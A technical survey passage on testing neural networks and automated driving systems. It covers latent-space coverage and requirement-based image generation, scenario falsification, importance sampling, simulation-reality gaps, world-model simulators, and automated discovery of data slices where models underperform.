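Random codes are almost never close to the origin, even though the probability density is highest there. The squared length of a standard normal code is the sum of its squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. In 100 dimensions, the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A typical code therefore has a length close to 10, and 99% of codes have lengths between 8.2 and 11.8.

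A cell around the origin that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in every dimension has corners √(100 × 0.25) = 5 from the origin, so the whole cell is closer to the origin than the shell that contains nearly all codes. The probability that a single coordinate falls between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.383. The probability that all 100 do is 0.383¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴², so no realistic number of random images would include one from this cell.

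Input Distribution Coverage lets the tester choose what share of all codes the tests should represent, such as 95% for an ordinary system or 99.999% for a critical one. This share determines the inner and outer radius of a shell around the origin. Test images with codes outside the shell do not count, and neither do combinations of intervals that cannot occur inside it. For nine dimensions and a share of 99%, the radii are about 1.3 and 4.9. If each dimension has 20 equally probable intervals, the two middle ones run from about −0.13 to 0.13. A combination of only middle intervals reaches at most 0.38 from the origin, so it falls inside the inner radius and is excluded.

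This correction is small for ordinary codes. When all intervals are equally probable, all cells are too, so at most 1% of them can lie entirely outside a shell that contains 99% of codes. The radii matter much more when a tester wants rare images. CIT4DNN, which generates tests instead of measuring them, can target a thin shell far from the typical length.

For example, in two dimensions, cuts at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 give four equally probable intervals per dimension and 16 cells. Suppose the tester wants codes with lengths between 2.90 and 3.26, which are rare because they are unusually long. The four cells around the origin contain none. The cell with the first coordinate between −0.67 and 0 and the second above 0.67 contains some, but a code drawn at random from it is usually too short. So CIT4DNN solves for a code that satisfies both the cell's limits and the length limits, such as (−0.2,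 3.0), whose length is 3.01.

This calculation doesn't depend on the images, so any generator with the same number of standard normal code dimensions can reuse the list of cells. Swapping the dimensions gives another valid list.

### Faults found with CIT4DNN

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues tested CIT4DNN on five datasets, dividing each dimension into 20 intervals and covering every feasible combination of intervals across any three dimensions. They trained two networks on each dataset and counted a fault when the two gave different labels. For the two datasets where the networks return an angle, they counted a fault when the angles had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

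The ordinary codes in the next table come from the shell that contains 99% of all codes. The rare ones are unusually short or long, and only about one random code in 10,000 is as rare:

| Images | Code dimensions | Faults among tests with ordinary codes | Faults among tests with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9 | 5.2% of 14,658 | 19.6% of 16,073 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 12 | 24.4% of 17,777 | 27.0% of 18,366 |
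| SVHN (house numbers) | 30 | 18.6% of 29,702 | 24.6% of 29,717 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 12.9% of 13,504 | 17.0% of 15,446 |
| Udacity (simulated driving) | 23 | 6.0% of 26,028 | 6.0% of 26,071 |

Rare codes produced more faults on four of the five datasets and made no difference on the fifth. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs rather than a model's weaknesses, so its tests may miss those weaknesses.

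The fault rates for ordinary codes are suspiciously high. The two MNIST networks are 99.05% and 98.53% accurate on real test images. At least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 2.4% of those images. They disagreed on more than twice that percentage of generated digits with ordinary codes. The SVHN networks can disagree on at most 8.3% of real images, but they disagreed on 18.6% of generated ones. The generated images are evidently harder than real ones, and some may not show a clear digit. The test can also miss faults, because an image counts as a pass when both networks make the same mistake.

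In the ordinary shell, random sampling took 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN to cover all three-way combinations. For rare MNIST codes, CIT4DNN covered all the combinations in 74 seconds, while an hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion codes and covered 88% of them. This comparison measured coverage and time, so it does not show whether the same number of random tests would have found as many faults, which Duran and Ntafos asked about ordinary programs.

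Sinvad, the older tool that adds noise to codes, ran for five hours per dataset, while CIT4DNN took less than 15 minutes. With ordinary codes, Sinvad found more faults than CIT4DNN on MNIST (842 against 671) and fewer on the other two datasets. A second round with swapped dimensions raised CIT4DNN's MNIST total to 1,339.

Dola and colleagues also checked whether covering code dimensions produces digits that differ in ways people can describe. They placed generated digits on a map by boldness, slant and number of separate pen strokes. Digits from ordinary and rare codes together filled more of this map than those from DeepHyperion-CS, a later version of DeepHyperion that searches such maps directly. CIT4DNN took less than two minutes, while DeepHyperion-CS took an hour.

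### Images from written requirements

The cells of a latent space are not labeled by what their images show, so a tester cannot select the one with a car close ahead. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) lets the tester describe the images in words. One of its 23 requirements is that a driving network must not accelerate if there is a vehicle in front, in the same lane and within 10 meters. The "if" clause describes the images to generate, and the rest of the requirement determines which outputs pass.

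Asking Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, for such a scene did not work well, as some cars drove the wrong way and the camera height varied. Mozumder and colleagues therefore used software to label the training images with the terms in the requirements. For each requirement, they then trained a small add-on to Flux on the images that met its condition, which took about 80 minutes per add-on for the driving images. On average over 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the generated images met their condition, according to classifiers trained to recognize the terms.

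Each requirement defines something close to an equivalence class, and Mozumder and colleagues tested it with 1,000 images at a time instead of one. For nine of the 19 requirements, the network passed more than 90% of the tests but not all. A single test of any of these nine would probably have passed, even though the class seems to contain failures. They examined failing images by hand only where the pass rate was below 90%, so some of these rarer failures may come from bad images.

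The hand checks showed how a generator can produce false failures. One requirement was that the car accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 meters ahead in its lane. About 11% of the tests failed. In all 30 failures that the researchers sampled, a vehicle was within 10 meters, so the requirement did not apply. They suspected that the generator had not learned to judge distance.

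After they trained a new add-on without the images that had a vehicle 16 to 25 meters ahead, only one test in 1,000 failed. But the requirement covers those scenes, so removing them narrowed the class that the later tests examined. The reported false-positive rates of below 11.5% are easy to misread because they are shares of all tests rather than of failures. For this requirement, every sampled failure was a false positive.

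Another failure exposed a vague requirement. The driving network often did not slow down for a red or yellow light, and the images on which it failed showed lights far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest specifying a distance, such as 25 meters, in the requirement.

### Changing one feature or moving toward another label

Two 2026 methods start from single images instead of cells. Detect, by Chen, Weissl and Stocco, changes one StyleGAN latent value at a time and records how much the network's score changes. A vision-language model then judges whether the altered feature should matter. When Detect changed the eyebrows or the light on a face, a glasses detector became less confident and sometimes reversed its prediction.

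This works only if each number controls one feature. Chen and colleagues cite a separation score of 0.75 for the StyleGAN numbers they use, and 0.54 for the code from which the generator calculates them. Because the separation is imperfect, a change to the glasses can also alter the eyebrows or the shading. Chen and colleagues ignore small side effects if the change clearly affects a relevant feature.

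*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which moves the code of an image toward the codes of images with other labels, taking three steps that each cover a tenth of the distance. For example, the code of a handwritten 3 might move three tenths of the way toward that of an 8. LATTE then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of code parts, which should keep the image plausible. Two Fashion MNIST networks disagreed on 4,726 of the 10,000 images generated by LATTE and on 2,696 of the 10,000 generated by CIT4DNN.

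When testing a single network, LATTE counts a failure whenever the network's answer differs from its answer to the original image. But a 3 moved partway toward an 8 may be ambiguous, and a changed answer may be reasonable, so Duan and colleagues treat the change as a sign of instability rather than a proven error. They used DINOv2, not human labelers, to measure how far each image had moved from its original, and the distances were smaller than for Sinvad and Mimicry. More steps produced more failures but also larger distances, so some of the additional failures may be images whose correct label had changed.

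### Filtering unusable images

A generated image can be invalid, meaning that it shows nothing the network is meant to handle. It can also be a valid image of something else, so the expected label is wrong. A filter for unrealistic images catches only the first problem, so it would accept a clear 8 generated from a 3.

Input Distribution Coverage includes such a filter, but uses it to exclude unrealistic tests from the coverage score. The filter calculates how probable an image is according to the VAE, then trains the encoder further on that image alone. If this raises the probability a lot, the image is unlike the training data. The tester sets the cutoff using images known to be unlike that data, such as handwritten digits for a VAE trained on dSprites. Without the filter, even pure static could add to the coverage, because the encoder would assign it a code.

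People can also check the label, but only for a sample. Mozumder and colleagues examined 30 failures in each of ten cases. If a tester checks 30 failures and finds that none are false, the true share of false failures could still be almost 10%.

### Full coverage of an incomplete space

Coverage of 100% applies only to the latent codes of a particular generator, which may be unable to produce images like many real ones. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues used a separate image network to measure what share of real test images had a generated image nearby. The share was 90% for runways, 75% for digits and only 27% for Udacity, yet CIT4DNN reached 100% three-way coverage on all of them. If the training images show no snow, the decoder has little chance of drawing any, and the omission will not show up as an empty cell.

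The cells do not ensure uniform behavior either, and the test results can hardly show whether behavior within a cell is uniform. Nine dimensions with 20 intervals each give 512 billion cells, and CIT4DNN has about 15,000 tests, so two tests rarely share a cell. The same is true of Cheng and Yan's divisions.

The network is also unlikely to behave uniformly within a cell, because an encoder that reduces 153,600 color values to 23 numbers has to discard most fine detail. A photograph and a slightly altered copy can therefore share a cell even when the network labels only one of them correctly. The decoder cannot reproduce most of this detail, so tests generated from the cell are unlikely to include the altered copy.

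## Searching simulated driving scenarios for failures

A test generated from a latent code checks how a network labels one image. Car makers also need to know whether the whole driving system, from the camera to the brakes, avoids a crash. Testers check this in a simulator, which generates the images, so they only have to describe the traffic situation. This description, called a *scenario*, often consists of only a few numbers.

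*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail for scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. "A slower car cuts in", meaning that it moves into the lane ahead, is a functional scenario, and a formal version of that sentence is an abstract one. Adding ranges for the speeds and gaps makes it logical, and choosing single values makes it concrete. Testers can combine such values systematically, as in ComOpT, or search for values that cause failures.

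### A cut-in described by two numbers

Suppose a car closes in on the car that cuts in at *v* = 10 m/s. Its driving system takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the other car keeps its speed. The gap shrinks by 10 × 0.5 = 5 m before the brakes act and by 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m during braking, so the car needs a gap of 15 m. The safety score is the actual gap *g* minus the needed gap:

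*s* = *g* − (0.5*v* + *v*²/10).

The car crashes if the score is negative. The boundary is the curve where the score is zero:

| Closing speed | Lost during reaction | Lost during braking | Needed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |

If a simple controller brakes this way whenever a car enters its lane, the outcome depends only on speed and gap. The controlled car avoids a crash everywhere above the curve and crashes everywhere below it, so boundary tests work as they did for the speed warning. At 10 m/s, a tester would try gaps of 14 and 16 m. The curve has only two unknown constants, the reaction time and the braking rate, so locating it precisely at two speeds determines the whole curve.

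### A failure inside the safe side

Now suppose the car detects others with a camera and a neural network, and the network detects the other car one second late when the sun is between 11.5 and 12.5 degrees above the horizon. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car then needs a gap of 25 m instead of 15 m to avoid a collision. If the gap is 20 m, the car normally avoids the collision with 5 m to spare. With the late detection, it starts braking only 5 m from the other car and hits it at a relative speed of about 7 m/s.

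The formula gives this scenario a score of +5, the same as for any other sun angle. If gaps range up to 60 m and sun angles from 0 to 90 degrees, the failures take up 0.25% of the safe side at this speed. A hundred random tests on the safe side would have a 78% chance of missing them all. Tests at the boundary of 15 m would probably miss them too, unless one used a sun angle of about 12 degrees.

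### Falsification step by step

*Falsification* is an automated search for a scenario in which the system violates a stated requirement. It usually works like this:

1. The tester writes the requirement in a formal language such as signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities may change over time.
2. The tester chooses the parameters to vary and their ranges.
3. A simulator runs one scenario and records quantities such as the distance between the cars at each moment.
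4. A program turns the recording into a score that is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it violated it.
5. An optimizer uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario, and the search repeats steps 3 to 5 until it finds a negative score or runs out of time.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the rules for computing the score. The score of a simple condition is the margin by which it is met. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. For example, if the distance to a pedestrian must always be more than 2.5 m and the recorded distances are 20, 9, 4 and 6 m, the score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

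If the requirement also says that the speed must always stay below 14 m/s, and the car's top speed is 13 m/s, the second part scores 1. The whole requirement then scores 1 too. In km/h the second part would score 3.6 and the whole would score 1.5, so the choice of units can decide which part of a requirement the search works on. Researchers call this score "robustness", a different meaning from those the word has in avionics and machine learning.

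Testers use several kinds of optimizer to lower the score. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the score of each untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is, and then picks a scenario that could plausibly score very low. It suits slow simulations with few parameters. Evolutionary search, which DeepJanus uses, keeps the lowest-scoring scenarios and makes random changes to them. Reinforcement learning trains a program to control another road user moment by moment, rewarding it when the driving system comes closer to failing. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that recent methods of this kind tend to exploit failures they have already found and cover others poorly.

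In the cut-in at 10 m/s, an optimizer might try gaps of 40, 30, 20 and 14 m, with scores of 25, 15, 5 and −1. It finds a crash on the fourth run, but no car with these brakes and this reaction time could avoid that crash by braking. The scores don't lead the optimizer to the late detection, because they don't depend on the sun angle outside the one-degree band. It finds the band only if it happens to try an angle inside it.

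### Searching only where the network matters

Dreossi and colleagues exclude such unavoidable crashes by analyzing the network and the rest of the car separately. In their simulation, a car with an emergency braking system approaches a stationary car. Radar measures distances up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and an image classifier. They mapped which combinations of starting speed (up to 40 mph) and distance (up to 60 m) lead to a crash if the classifier is always right, and then if it is always wrong. A missed detection matters only for combinations that are safe on the first map and unsafe on the second.

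They then looked for misclassified images that match these combinations, varying the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The classifier, AlexNet, often missed a car in the middle of the road. With such an image, a run starting at 27 mph and 45 m from the other car scored −23.86, which means a crash. When the researchers moved the car in the image to the side, AlexNet recognized it and the score rose to 9.09. Other missed detections were harmless, such as one in a run starting at 28 mph and 50 m, which still scored 9.93.

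The researchers also tested a second classifier, Inception-v3, on 1,000 images spread evenly over the three features rather than chosen by following scores. It made one error surrounded by correct answers, much like the late detection at one sun angle. The error happened to be harmless because the other car was less than 5 m away and the system uses the classifier only beyond 30 m.

### What the main tools add

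S-TaLiRo, a tool from 2011, uses optimization and random search to look for violations of temporal-logic requirements. The tester supplies a simulation model and a formula that states the requirement.

Scenic is a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes, such as scenes in which a pedestrian starts to cross after 7 to 15 seconds. VerifAI draws scenarios from the program, runs them in a simulator, scores them, and keeps tables of the safe and unsafe ones. The tester can then look for patterns in the tables, such as clusters of failures.

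Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure, so a crash that depends on very odd behavior by a pedestrian counts for less than one that could happen under ordinary conditions.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. If a falsifier produces 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, that does not mean the system crashes 5% of the time, because the search favored scenarios that were likely to end in a crash. To estimate a rate, the tester needs the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of inputs the system will receive in use.

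Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves too small a gap. A tester who draws scenarios from the operational profile needs about a million runs, with about 100 crashes among them, to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10%. *Importance sampling* instead draws them from a distribution *Q* that makes crashes common, and corrects for this with weights. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in use, the estimated crash rate after *n* runs is

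(1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over all runs that ended in a crash.

If *Q* makes the gap too small in half of all runs and leaves relative probabilities otherwise unchanged, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A hundred runs then give a standard error of 10%, which would take 10,000 times as many runs without *Q*.

The saving applies only to the crashes that *Q* makes common. Suppose the late detection at a certain sun angle causes crashes in another 1 in 1,000 cut-ins, which raises the true rate to 11 in 10,000. *Q* produces these crashes in only about 1 run in 2,000, so 100 runs have a 95% chance of including none. The tester will usually report a rate close to 1 in 10,000, about one-eleventh of the true rate, with a narrow margin of error.

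Choosing *Q* by hand is feasible with two parameters but harder in dense traffic, where several vehicles make decisions every moment and almost all of them are harmless. Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), used reinforcement learning to decide when the surrounding vehicles should make a dangerous maneuver. They removed the harmless moments from the training data so that the rare critical ones counted for more. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also uses dense reinforcement learning to generate test environments.

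### From the simulator to the test track

A simulation can miss failures that occur in reality or report failures that do not. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first false confidence and the second a false alarm. They reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality, and only 61 combined more than one kind of measure, such as how realistic the sensor data were and how the car behaved. They recommend that researchers report how often false confidence and false alarms occur.

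In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran scenarios from VerifAI and Scenic on a test track. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three parameters varied: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centers of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated this requirement.

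The researchers chose seven of these tests and ran them 23 times with a real car, the Apollo driving software and a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was useful for choosing track tests, since five of the eight runs it had marked as unsafe were also unsafe on the track. Choosing tests this way saves effort, because eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Of the 15 track runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe, but these runs came from only five chosen tests, so they do not show how many of the other simulated passes would also be safe on the track.

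Repeated runs of the same concrete scenario on the track gave different results. In four runs of one unsafe test, the car hit the dummy once, came too close once and kept a safe distance twice. In five runs of another test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. The staff started the dummy by hand with a timer, which explains part of the variation. But results also varied between identical simulations, because the driving software did not always respond in the same way.

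Recordings from the track suggest why the car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, the software switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened after the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

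### Where simulation hides or invents failures

A later experiment shows the causes more clearly. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a small car and a detailed simulation of it. They compared a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands with a modular system that has separate software for detecting obstacles by laser, planning a path and steering. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on a real track and a program inserts virtual objects into its sensor data.

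| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, course with obstacles at a turn | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the first row, the simulation showed more failures than occurred in reality, and in the next two it showed fewer. To find the cause for the modular system, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the real failures came from perception errors that the simulated sensor had not reproduced. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row, but it needs a physical car and runs no faster than real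 time. The experiments had few runs and used a small car indoors, without rain or traffic.

Some researchers use simulation only to compare systems. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar route with an ordinary one at the same place with the same traffic, so any drop in performance comes from the one difference between them. It does not claim that its results carry over directly to real roads.

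### Simulators learned from data

Neural reconstruction builds a simulated scene from the recording of a real drive and can draw the view from positions the car never reached. This gives testers pairs of real and simulated results for the same scene. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use such pairs to correct a small real sample with a larger simulated one. If the simulated distances to other vehicles in the real sample's scenes are smaller than in a larger set of scenes, the real sample was probably unusually tight as well, and the method raises the estimate accordingly. With *n* pairs, *k* further simulated scenes and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate falls to

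1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

times that of the real sample alone.

In Luo and colleagues' test of an automated car, the correlation between simulated and real results exceeded 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane center. At intersections, 138 real drives with simulated counterparts and 781 further simulated scenes gave as precise an estimate of the closest distance as 807 real drives alone. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the method gave almost no benefit at first. The method estimates averages, and a simulator that predicts the average distance well could still be wrong about the few cut-ins that end in a crash.

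*World models* go further than reconstruction. These networks generate the next camera images from the earlier ones and the car's actions, so they can produce scenes that nobody recorded. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) finds that a model trained mostly on routine driving can turn an impending collision into a harmless outcome while the video still looks plausible. A cut-in with a gap of 14 m at 10 m/s might then end without a crash in the generated video, and the tester would wrongly record a pass. Adding real accident videos to the training data helped, but a model that generates too many collisions would favor unnecessary braking.

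Failures in generated scenes need checking too. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that dangerous-looking events include both real failures of the driving system and artifacts of the simulation. They propose measuring a test campaign by its valid events instead of its raw number of failures. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks that its world model does not cause the failures it records.

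ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, and it requires developers to treat conditions outside a system's declared limits as a source of risk. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and ISO 34503 covers how to specify the conditions in which an automated car may drive. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) that nobody has adapted such standards to world models, so developers have no agreed criterion for when to trust a world model's results.

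Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. The first requires only that the video look realistic. The second requires the simulated world to respond to the car's actions, and the third requires its developers to state the conditions and the length of time for which those responses are valid. The fourth requires that testers be able to tell simulator failures from driving system failures. The fifth requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes.

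The researchers applied parts of the first three levels to two world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Vista's video was more realistic by the standard measure, but it showed the commanded maneuver in only 33% of the clips, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for random guessing. The average error in the car's path stayed within half a lane width (1.8 m) for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. The cut-in at 10 m/s takes 2.5 seconds from its start to the end of braking, so Vista would drift too far before the outcome is clear. Epona's average error would stay within 1.8 m for long enough, but an error of up to 1.8 m could still reverse the result of any cut-in whose gap is within 1.8 m of the boundary.

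## Finding groups of inputs where a model fails

A tester who searches simulated scenarios has to choose which parameters to vary, and can miss a fault that appears only at one sun angle if the sun angle isn't one of them. Testers can instead run the model on a large collection of labeled inputs first, then look for what the errors have in common. A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model does worse than average. *Slice discovery* is the automated search for such groups.

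### Collapsed lungs without a drain

A medical label often covers several kinds of case that look different, and developers rarely label each kind separately. A model can then do badly on one kind without this showing in its average performance. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

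One study examined a network trained on a public collection of chest X-rays to detect several conditions, including collapsed lung, which doctors usually treat by inserting a drain. A radiologist reviewing the missed cases noticed that many showed no drain, and then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it showed one. About 80% did.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

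Another network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist described as subtle. Reviewing errors by hand takes a specialist's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple clustering algorithm on the networks' internal values. For collapsed lungs, the algorithm produced a high-error cluster with drains in 17% of the images and a low-error cluster with drains in 84%. It did not separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

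### Searching table columns

When each input comes with described features, a program can search their combinations for slices. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 95% of 10,000 street photographs, and each photograph has a label for the time of day and one for the road surface:

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Accuracy | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95.0% | |
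| Night | 2,000 | 260 | 87.0% | 0.38 |
| Wet road | 2,500 | 260 | 89.6% | 0.29 |
| Night and wet road | 500 | 200 | 60.0% | 1.00 |

The *effect size* in the last column is the measure used by Slice Finder, a tool that Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present. It compares the average loss (here 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer) inside and outside a slice:

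√2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

For wet roads at night, the average loss is 0.4 inside the group and 0.032 outside it, with variances of 0.24 and 0.031. This gives an effect size of 1.00, where 0.8 is large by a common rule of thumb.

Slice Finder's main algorithm works in rounds:

1. It lists all slices defined by one column value and calculates their effect sizes.
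2. It keeps those above a threshold *T* and sorts them by size.
3. It runs Welch's *t*-test on each, which checks whether chance could explain the difference in loss, and reports the slices that pass.
4. It adds a second condition to the slices it did not report and starts again, until it has found as many slices as the tester asked for.

With *T* = 0.4, neither "night" nor "wet road" qualifies, and the second round finds their combination. With *T* = 0.3, "night" qualifies in the first round and the search doesn't divide it further. The tester then sees a group with 87% accuracy, although the detector is right on 96% of the dry nights in it.

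Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the most interesting slices. Their tool uses no effect-size test. It gives each slice the score

α × (average error in the slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / slice size − 1),

where *n* is the number of inputs and α sets how much the error counts relative to the size. With α = 0.95, wet nights score 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 19 = 5.7, and night alone scores 1.3. SliceLine also guarantees that it finds the highest-scoring slices. Adding a condition can never make a slice larger or add errors to it, so the program can rule out many combinations without checking them.

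At α = 0.5, the value in the paper's listing of the algorithm, SliceLine cannot report any slices. The score simplifies to *n* / (2 × slice size) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1). That share is at most 1, so the score is never positive, and SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores.

### Searching a network's internal representation

Most photographs come without such columns. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, rely instead on the network's last hidden layer, where similar inputs tend to have similar values. Their method moves a weighted region, the spotlight, through the space of these values toward high loss. An input with internal values *x*ᵢ gets the weight

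*k*ᵢ = max(0, 1 − τ × |*x*ᵢ − μ|²),

so the weight is 1 at the center μ and falls to zero farther away, faster if τ is large. The method chooses μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss,

(*k*₁ℓ₁ + … + *k*ₙℓₙ) / (*k*₁ + … + *k*ₙ),

on the condition that the weights add up to at least *S*.

For example, six images might lie on a line at positions 1 to 6, with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 1.5, 0.1, 1.2 and 1.4. Without the condition, the spotlight would shrink onto the third image, which has the highest loss. With *S* = 1.5, a spotlight centered there must also cover its neighbors, so its average loss falls to 1.03. A spotlight centered on the sixth image gives that image weight 1 and the fifth weight 0.5, so its average loss is 1.33. The condition favors groups of errors over isolated ones. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set *S* to 2% of the dataset. To find a second group, they reduce the losses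 of the inputs already covered and repeat the search.

For a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish. The model had been trained only on English and consistently classified these reviews as negative. The results for chest X-rays were ambiguous, and the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to interpret some groups.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use an outside model such as CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers (*embeddings*) in the same space. Domino assumes that the images come from several groups. It models how likely an image with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and predicted label *ŷ* is under group *j* as

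P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ.

It adds these values over all groups and fits the groups to make the observed images as likely as possible. Increasing γ puts more weight on grouping images by type of error and less on grouping them by appearance.

To name a group, Domino takes the group's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of inputs with the group's most common label. It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. If a classifier labels photographs of empty skies as birds, the phrase should be something like "sky".

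### How well the methods find known slices

Because the full set of a real model's weaknesses is unknown, researchers mostly test these methods on weaknesses they have created. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, the model did poorly on a known group of inputs, called a slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, and others were often mislabeled or appeared together with another feature. Their method, Domino, found the slice in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For photographs, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. But where the model relied on a correlated feature, grouping images by their correct and predicted labels worked better than Domino's clustering.

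The ranking of methods depends on the test. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, mislabeled chosen groups of training images so that classifiers would fail on them. They did this with synthetic images of simple shapes and with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and measured the share of these groups that each method found:

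| Method | Synthetic shapes | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot (their own method) | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Spotlight beat Domino on the shapes but clearly lost to it on the photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient definition of success there. They attribute part of the change to CLIP, whose training images were probably more like the photographs than the shapes. All the methods also found a smaller share of the classifier's weaknesses when it had more of them, and earlier benchmarks had mostly used classifiers with only one.

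*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares methods on 886 cases from a public benchmark. Its new method came first, usually followed by Domino, Spotlight and, in last place, PlaneSpot, which had won the previous comparison. In all three evaluations, the researchers' own method did best overall. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standardized evaluation. A tester therefore cannot choose a method from published rankings alone.

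### Whether people can name the common feature

A developer can act on a slice only after someone describes it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs in which a network had to detect an object such as a train or broccoli. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of the network's errors. For each group, the students described where the network does badly.

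The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and checked the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. Of 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. The share that were correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

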